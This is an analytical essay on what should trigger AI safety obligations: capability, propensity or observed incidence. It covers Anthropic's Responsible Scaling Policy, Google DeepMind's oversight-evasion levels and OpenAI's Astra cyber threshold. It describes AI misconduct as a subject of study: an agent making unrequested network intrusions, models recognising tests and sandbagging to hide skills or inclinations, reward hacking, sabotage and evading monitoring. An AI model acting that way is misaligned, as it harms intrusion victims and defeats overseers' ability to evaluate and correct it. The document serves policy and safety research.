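# Capability, propensity or observed incidence as the trigger for AI safety obligations

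## What a safety rule can be keyed to

Governments and AI companies have written rules that require extra precautions for only some AI models. Each rule has an obligation and a trigger. The obligation is what somebody must do, such as run further tests, protect the model's files against theft, hold back a release, or report an event to a regulator. The trigger is the fact that, once established, puts the obligation into effect. It determines how early the obligation begins and what somebody must measure first.

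The main things a safety rule can be keyed to are capability, propensity and incidence. Capability is what a model can do when someone, or the model itself, tries to get it done. Propensity is how often a model does something, given the chance, in a stated range of situations. Incidence is how often the behaviour has been detected in real use. For example, a locksmith can open most front doors (capability), rarely opens one uninvited (propensity), and may or may not have a burglary on record (incidence).

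The terms "capability" and "propensity" entered AI policy largely through *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper divided evaluations for very large harms into "dangerous capability evaluations", which test whether a model could cause such harm, and "alignment evaluations", which test whether it has the propensity to. The capabilities it listed included hacking, weapons acquisition and persuasion. Its alignment evaluations covered such things as seeking power and resisting shutdown. Company policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, mostly adopted the capability half. According to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the most common kind of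 threshold in such policies by early 2025 was the capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance at which a company must strengthen its safeguards.

### One model, measured three ways

A hypothetical AI agent carries out 5 million computer tasks a day for its users with little supervision. It succeeds in 40% of its attempts to break into a network, and it makes such an attempt without being asked in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. That makes 500 unrequested attempts a day, of which 200 succeed. If the victims and the developer together detect 10% of successful intrusions, they notice 20 a day.

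Before release, testers can easily find a model's hacking ability by telling it to break into practice networks. A model with a 40% success rate has about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of failing ten independent tries in a row, so a morning's work would probably reveal the skill. The propensity to break in without being told to is much harder to find, because testers have to assign ordinary tasks and wait for an attempt. If the model attempts a break-in on one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no attempt. Incidence is zero for every model before release.

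After release, the model still succeeds in 40% of its attempts, unless users find better tools or prompts. Its propensity to attempt intrusions can now be measured from the traffic, if someone examines enough of it. Incidence can now be measured too, but late, because only one intrusion in ten is detected and the first one noticed is on average the tenth. Dividing 20 noticed intrusions by 5 million tasks gives a rate of 1 in 250,000, when the true rate of successful intrusions is 1 in 25,000 and the rate of attempts is 1 in 10,000. A rule that counts only harm also leaves out the 300 attempts that fail each day, which are near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

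Small changes to the example show what each measurement depends on.

| Version of the model | Success when it tries | Unprompted attempts | Successful intrusions a day | Noticed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 40% | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 200 | 20 |
| 5,000 tasks a day, not 5 million | 40% | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Half of successful intrusions detected | 40% | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 200 | 100 |
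| Less skilled | 4% | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 20 | 2 |
| Never tries unprompted | 40% | None | 0 | 0 |

An incidence rule can be based only on the last column, which depends on the number of customers and the quality of the monitoring as well as on the model. If the same model handled 5,000 tasks a day, anyone relying on that column would wait about 50 days for the first detected intrusion.

### Misuse and the model's own conduct

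In the example, the model attempted intrusions that nobody had asked for. Suppose instead that fifty criminals each order ten intrusions a day from the model. If it complies, there are again 500 attempts and 200 successes, but the total no longer depends on how often the model attempts intrusions unprompted. Capability is therefore the natural measure for misuse, because the criminals supply the intent and use the model for its skill.

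Capability is still an imperfect measure of misuse risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the risk also depends on how many malicious people there are, how competent they are and how willing they are to use the model. The model's tendency to refuse matters too, and Shevlane and colleagues included resistance to malicious users among the things an alignment evaluation should look for. But an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies, so the average refusal rate over ordinary requests is a poor guide to this risk.

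Harm from the model's own conduct needs skill, inclination and opportunity together. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, writes the expected loss from a given kind of failure as a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

If an unprompted attempt counts as the failure and a successful intrusion as the harm, the first two factors in the example are 1/10,000 and 0.4 for each task. The second factor reflects both the agent's capability and any barriers between the attempt and the victim. An agent running on a computer with no network connection has the same skill as a connected one, and perhaps the same inclination, but no opportunity to intrude.

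Some experimental evidence supports measuring both capability and propensity. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) pushed six families of models towards or away from traits such as risk aversion, then predicted how they would do on test questions. Predictions that combined capabilities with propensities were more accurate than predictions from either alone. The questions were deliberately easy multiple-choice items, very different from network intrusions, so the result is better evidence for the general idea than for any particular safety test.

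Their criticism of existing propensity tests bears more directly on triggers. A single score depends heavily on the mix of situations in the test. If a locked server blocks the way in every task, the example model might attempt an intrusion in 1 task of 100. That figure and 1 in 10,000 could both be right. This is why the definition of propensity includes "a stated range of situations". Existing tests also tend not to separate propensity from capability, so a model that is unable to find the server looks well behaved.

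### Triggers and discharge evidence

The fact that triggers a duty can differ from the fact that satisfies it. For example, a rule might bar a developer from releasing a model that can break into a quarter of a set of practice networks until the developer shows that successful intrusions will be very rare. The example model meets that threshold. Another accurate capability test would not help the developer, because the model does have the skill. The developer needs discharge evidence, which is evidence that satisfies an obligation once it has been triggered. Such evidence could show that the model refuses criminals even under pressure, or that a filter stops the intrusions the model attempts on its own.

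Shevlane and colleagues used this structure in 2023. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* that people misuse it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. Deploying such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that it will behave as intended. Capability therefore triggers the obligation, and propensity matters afterwards, as part of meeting it. The capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues describe work the same way. A company may proceed if the model is below the threshold, or if it is above the threshold and adequate safeguards are in place.

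A rule triggered by capability can still rely heavily on propensity tests when a developer asks permission to proceed. If those tests are weak, the decision to grant permission rests on weak evidence. Arguments about whether a rule "uses" capability or propensity can therefore go wrong if they consider only the trigger or only the conditions for permission.

### False alarms, misses and clean tests

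A trigger gives a false alarm when it switches a duty on for a model that would have done no harm, and a miss when the duty stays off and the model does harm. The last row of the table, the skilled model that never tries unprompted, sets off a capability trigger. If the duty exists to prevent misuse, that is no false alarm, since a criminal could use the skill tomorrow. If the duty exists to prevent intrusions by the model on its own account, it is one. Incidence can give false alarms as well, for instance when a reported intrusion turns out to be a security firm's authorised test. (Training compute, which some rules use as a stand-in for capability, errs in both directions: as the Frontier Model Forum notes, it can let through small models with harmful abilities and catch large harmless ones.)

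Capability tests miss abilities when testers make too little effort to elicit them. Shevlane and colleagues cite GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. This makes a capability much harder to rule out than to establish. Kaur (2026) quantifies the difference in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a test procedure has a 1% chance of a false positive, one reproduced harmful output multiplies by 100 the odds that the model is capable of it. A run of failed attempts barely changes the odds that some other method would have succeeded.

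For propensity, the number of clean trials sets a limit on what a test can show. Suppose a model does something at a rate *p* per trial. The chance that *n* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible at the usual 95% level, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so after *n* trials with no event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, for series of more than 30 patients. The rule closely matches the exact equation. For bounds of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the rule requires 30, 300 and 3,000 trials with no event, and the exact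 equation requires 29, 299 and 2,995.

In the example, the rule puts the rate of attempts below 0.3% after a clean test of 1,000 tasks. At 5 million tasks a day, that is compatible with up to 15,000 attempts a day, thirty times the true number. Showing that the model makes fewer than one attempt a day would take 15 million clean tasks, or three days of its traffic. Kaur reaches the same conclusion for published safety benchmarks, which are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

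The rule is much more useful for testing a safeguard, since testers can stage attempts instead of waiting for them. If a filter stops all 300 staged intrusions, it probably lets through fewer than 1 in 100. If real attempts resemble the staged ones, at most about 5 of the 500 daily attempts would get past the filter, and at most about 2 would succeed.

All of these figures depend on assumptions that AI tests often violate. The trials must be independent, but rewordings of one prompt are not. Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a more serious problem. Kaur argues that if a model follows a single policy of behaving well whenever it suspects a test, adding more trials reveals little about what it does at other times. The test tasks must also resemble real ones, and the model, its tools and its instructions must stay the same after testing.

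The bound also assumes that testers notice every event. If they catch only one attempt in ten, it rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*. Medicine has the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical trials, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection was, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. For drugs already on sale, regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Counts of AI incidents that rely on voluntary reports have the same defect.

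In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use pre-release tests to forecast harmful answers across much larger numbers of queries. For each test query, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, which can be tiny without being zero, and extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

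*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes an attempt to make the test realistic. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic, so they could compare estimated propensity directly with measured incidence. Across about 1.3 million conversations and several releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning credit in training by a shortcut). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and measured 35.2. For that model, assuming that nothing had changed since its predecessor was about as accurate overall, though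 the simulation did better on the behaviours whose rates had changed most. An error of a factor of five may be acceptable for deciding what to investigate further, but it makes a legal threshold set at a particular rate hard to apply. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would also probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

Researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They judged the science of evaluating both propensities and capabilities "not fully mature", noting that unexpected capabilities and tendencies often come to light only after release and that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. This is a bigger problem for discharging a duty than for triggering one. A capability trigger requires a tester to show only that the model reached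 the threshold, whereas a developer usually has to show that something will not happen to discharge the duty.

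## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and had issued nine versions of it by July 2026. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks. No other AI company has used a capability trigger for as long, so the policy's history is the best available evidence of what happens to such a trigger as models approach it.

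### How the policy originally worked

The original mechanism had four steps:

1. Anthropic defined a capability threshold. One example, in later wording, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
2. It tested its models for that ability at set intervals: whenever effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or every three months.
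3. Once a model reached the threshold, Anthropic owed a stronger package of safeguards against misuse and theft. It called these packages AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its models of 2023 were at ASL-2, and ASL-3 came next.
4. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would not deploy the model, or train more powerful ones, until they were.

Anthropic also wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level, which would leave time to build the safeguards. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first year. It reported that its techniques could not confidently predict this margin and that one round of tests finished three days late. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by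 step, the latter of which had revealed unsuspected ability in GPT-3. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models.

Version 2.0, which came out with that review, dropped the fixed margin and lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic would now make an affirmative case that each model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, rather than rely on tests specified in advance. Under the 2025 text of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below a threshold, or if they were above it and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

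This shifted the burden of proof, because the obligations now applied when Anthropic could not show that a model lacked a capability. That is more cautious, but evidence that a capability is absent is the hardest kind to get, and more of it is needed as models improve.

### The activation of ASL-3

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for it. The company had concluded that it could not rule out that the model crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that the model did. It had ruled this out for every earlier model.

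The most concrete evidence came from an uplift trial, an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without a model's help. Anthropic described it in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Small groups of participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The internet-only group scored 25% on average. The group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, about 1.7 times as high, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

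Someone who can write a plan may still be far from able to build a weapon, and scores within each group varied by 11 to 13 percentage points. If the policy had required proof of dangerous capability, people could have argued about the result for months. But the policy's obligations applied unless that capability could be ruled out, so the result was enough to trigger them.

The safeguards were ready, so no pause was needed. They included classifiers (separate models that screen conversations for weapons-related content), rewards for people who found ways around the safeguards, and better protection against theft of the model. Eight days before the launch, though, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. Version 2.2 of the policy no longer required ASL-3 to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the weapons threat depended on large numbers of people reaching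 an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft by one of a few employees. That argument seems reasonable to me for biological weapons, but it also illustrates a general weakness.

 A company that writes both the trigger and the duty can adjust either one just before they meet.

### Ruling out automated research

The threshold for AI research proved much harder to test. Anthropic added it in October 2024, arguing that a model able to speed up AI development could produce advances faster than anyone could evaluate them. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work at the company, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. If a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to set out the main risks from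 the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated research tests, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to rule anything out. In the system card, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

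The survey had only sixteen respondents. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, sixteen answers of "no" would be compatible with up to 17% of staff thinking "yes" (0.83^16 is about 0.05). The survey also measured opinions, which can be wrong. In a 2025 experiment by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower.

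In its log for 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the AI R&D-4 threshold was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It maintained that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In effect, the company provided evidence that it had met a duty it said did not yet apply. The same kind of doubt had earlier been enough to trigger ASL-3.

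The non-profit METR (2026) then reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of Anthropic's staff survey, and noted that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that research would accelerate greatly well before it was fully automated.

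METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own testing and the absence of public reports of the model automating a key field of research. The absence of reports is incidence evidence. It was available only because the model had been in use for months, so a company can't rely on this kind of evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

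The difficulty persisted. The full title of a November post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Why version 3.0 dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the log entry on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new version separated what the company would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. The strictest measures went into the recommendations, and Anthropic no longer promised to stop if it could not carry them out alone.

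Anthropic's main justification, repeated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is a collective action problem. The level of catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. This could leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

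The argument assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than those that overtake it, and that its pause has little influence on them. Every developer can believe that it is the more careful one. How much a pause influences other companies depends partly on what they have all promised. If each promises to stop only when the others do, someone has to be able to check that the others have stopped.

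Anthropic retained some conditional promises that address part of this problem. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If strong evidence shows that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will match their precautions, and delay until it does. To tell whether either condition holds, Anthropic would need to know a great deal about its rivals' unreleased models and security, and it concedes that it will often lack this information.

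Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, gave another reason for the change. If declaring a threshold crossed would halt a company's most valuable work, the people who weigh the evidence will be under pressure to find that it hasn't been crossed, or to define the threshold so that it hasn't. This pressure matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, because a few worried answers in a staff survey are much easier to dismiss than a model that has just broken into ten practice networks.

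Anthropic's record fits the argument fairly well. The company has twice declared that a threshold was met or could not be ruled out, in May 2025 and November 2026, and both times it could keep releasing models. But these are only two cases, and AI research did speed up in 2026, which would explain the second declaration without any change in incentives.

Even if Karnofsky is right about the incentive, making the duty cheaper is only one remedy, and it buys candour by giving up some of the protection. Another is to let somebody else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic itself writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties judged which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. (Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed legislation along these lines.)

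Without the pause, Anthropic still has some commitments that apply whatever its competitors do. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, lists them in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain at least the ASL-3 protections. At the threshold for sabotage by a model, it will describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring. At the threshold for automated research, it will pursue goals in a public document called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The weakness of this list is that only the danger Anthropic already knew how to handle has a firm duty attached, while the others require disclosure and effort. Anthropic says the roadmap goals "are not hard commitments", but argues that setting public goals and openly grading itself on them still pushes the company to do difficult work, and that risk reports every three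 to six months let outsiders judge the result.

A harsher criticism came on 18 November 2026, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. More than a thousand people signed within a week. The reply available in Anthropic's policy is the collective action argument that if the company stopped alone, less careful developers would build the same thing. That argument is weakest if Anthropic is in the lead. This is also the situation in which its conditional promise to delay applies, though Anthropic decides whether the promise applies in practice.

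### The thresholds in version 3.4

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What meets it | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others | What it recommends that every developer show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly likelier to cause a catastrophe |
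| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A model can stand in for the few world-class experts that a well-funded team would need | Extend those protections to more uses; advise governments | The same, even for well-resourced groups |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on a system that has extensive access and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge | Report on capabilities, propensities and monitoring | The system will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
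| Automated research | Models can replace the company's whole research staff, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, better attack testing, externally reviewed reports | Users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic heads the first column of its own version "Capability or usage threshold", and the row on misaligned systems shows why. Whether a model meets that row's threshold depends on both its capabilities and the opportunities its use gives it. A copy that writes marketing emails does not meet the threshold, while a copy of the same model that helps to train its own successor and test that successor's safety may. The threshold does not require any sign that the model is inclined to commit sabotage.

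Evidence about propensity is used after an obligation has been triggered, to help show that Anthropic has met it. Anthropic expects that the safety argument may at first rely heavily on what models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument would draw on some combination of restricted access, monitoring, tests showing that models cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

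In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic combined all of these. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown to the company. For the second claim it cited its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it had deliberately trained models badly, and an assessment of current models' behaviour. It then argued that its monitoring and restrictions would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment or from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Among the limitations, it listed the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken both the propensity and the capability evidence, since a model that knows it is being tested could hide a skill as well as an inclination.

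Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers working this way can find flaws in the reasoning but cannot check the underlying tests.

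### Twice the pace, observed or expected

Anthropic has rewritten the research threshold repeatedly and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under version 3.4 there are two ways to meet it. One is for models to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The other concerns the pace of progress, and has three parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
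- It must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

"Double the rate" means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Because gains multiply, two years' progress is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold. That is three normal years' progress (3 × 3 × 3), so algorithmic progress has to run at three times its old rate.

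The researchers themselves must speed up even more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out with a simple model in which algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)

With computing power fixed, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times, or roughly ten times once new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. The agreement is suggestive, but the staff figure has the same problem as staff surveys, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

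In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR had access to the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article comparing the documents, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

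On the same day METR published a much deeper study, for which its staff had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

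A sharp line at 2.0 is awkward to apply to these numbers. An outside evaluator with some of the best evidence any has ever had about an AI company still produced an interval with 2.0 well inside it. The result also depends on access to internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were added to the data, and that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump.

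Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for selling its shares to the public. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner notes that the day before the announcement, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

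One good reason to let expectation count is that by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment to the same filing that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A trigger that requires observation would repeat that mistake. A forecast of danger is also much easier to defend than a forecast of safety, because wrongly predicting danger leads only to some unnecessary precautions.

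However, outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast. The company has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers to speed up. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models. In this case Anthropic declared the threshold met, so the secrecy hid its reasons for caution. Under the same rule, a company could privately decide that it does *not* expect a doubling, and outsiders could not dispute that either.

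The effect of the declaration is less clear. Anthropic said that it was evaluating the implications. It had already finished one of the tasks on the list. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October Anthropic completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which it had compared with the combined efforts of the outsiders in its reward programme. Two of the stronger duties, compulsory external review of heavily redacted risk reports and the conditional promises to delay, apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross the research threshold. A company-wide forecast does not identify any such model. On a literal reading of the policy, Anthropic could have met the threshold in November 2026 without yet having a model to which those duties apply.

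### Google DeepMind and other companies

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a third version in September 2025. The framework uses "critical capability levels", and its levels for weapons and hacking work much like Anthropic's thresholds for weapons. The two companies differ more on misalignment. Google DeepMind's approach, which it describes as exploratory, considers whether a model could get away with undermining human control if it tried, whereas Anthropic considers how much people rely on a system and what it has access to.

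The answer depends on two skills. Situational awareness is the model's ability to work out the relevant facts about its own deployment, such as who is watching. Stealth is its ability to get round basic oversight. A model reaches the first level when it has enough of both skills that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control without further safeguards. The suggested safeguard is automatic monitoring of the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. A model reaches the second level when that monitoring is no longer enough. The company had research plans for this level but no settled safeguard.

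To measure these skills, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, described in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). None of the models they tried showed a worrying level of either. Testers can tell the model to evade oversight, without waiting for it to try unprompted, and if it fails when trying its hardest, its inclinations matter much less. But a model inclined to undermine control would have a reason to fail on purpose, so the test still has to assume some of the honesty it was meant to make unnecessary. That assumption is safest for weak models, which probably could not keep up the pretence.

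Google DeepMind has a level for automated research that applies to models the company *has used* to accelerate AI development, making progress substantially faster than in the past. Like Anthropic's threshold, it concerns the pace of progress, but it is based only on what has already happened, not on what the company expects.

In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies of this kind. Nearly all of them, including OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. xAI's August 2025 framework was one exception because it made a propensity score a condition of deployment. A model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe.

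## OpenAI's Astra model and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI published its capability-based policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. In August 2026 it concluded that its Astra model might have reached the framework's top level for cybersecurity, which no OpenAI model had reached before. OpenAI held back some of its work, whereas Anthropic did not have to stop anything when it activated ASL-3 because its safeguards were ready. The Astra case is therefore better evidence of how a capability trigger can delay a developer's work.

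OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for each of three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the lower threshold, High, significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model. A model at the upper threshold, Critical, could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

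In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With the right tools, it can find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and turn them into working attacks without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

Both conditions concern ability alone.

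### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Anthropic had applied the same standard of proof to ASL-3. OpenAI's framework allows this standard because its extra precautions during development also apply to models "forecasted to reach" Critical. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

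On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Most of the detailed evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same day and since amended. The card includes findings by outside testers, some less favourable than OpenAI's own.

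### The evidence of capability

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. However, the flaws were already public, so Astra could have learned about them in training. OpenAI found a clear sign of this contamination on one task, where the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one, and succeeded with that.

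OpenAI therefore built a replacement set of 20 serious flaws in the same software, all disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. It also discovered and used two zero-days during the test. These are stronger evidence than the perfect score, since a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has published.

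OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to break through the public version's defences. It took complete control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

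Irregular, an outside security company, had Astra attempt 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

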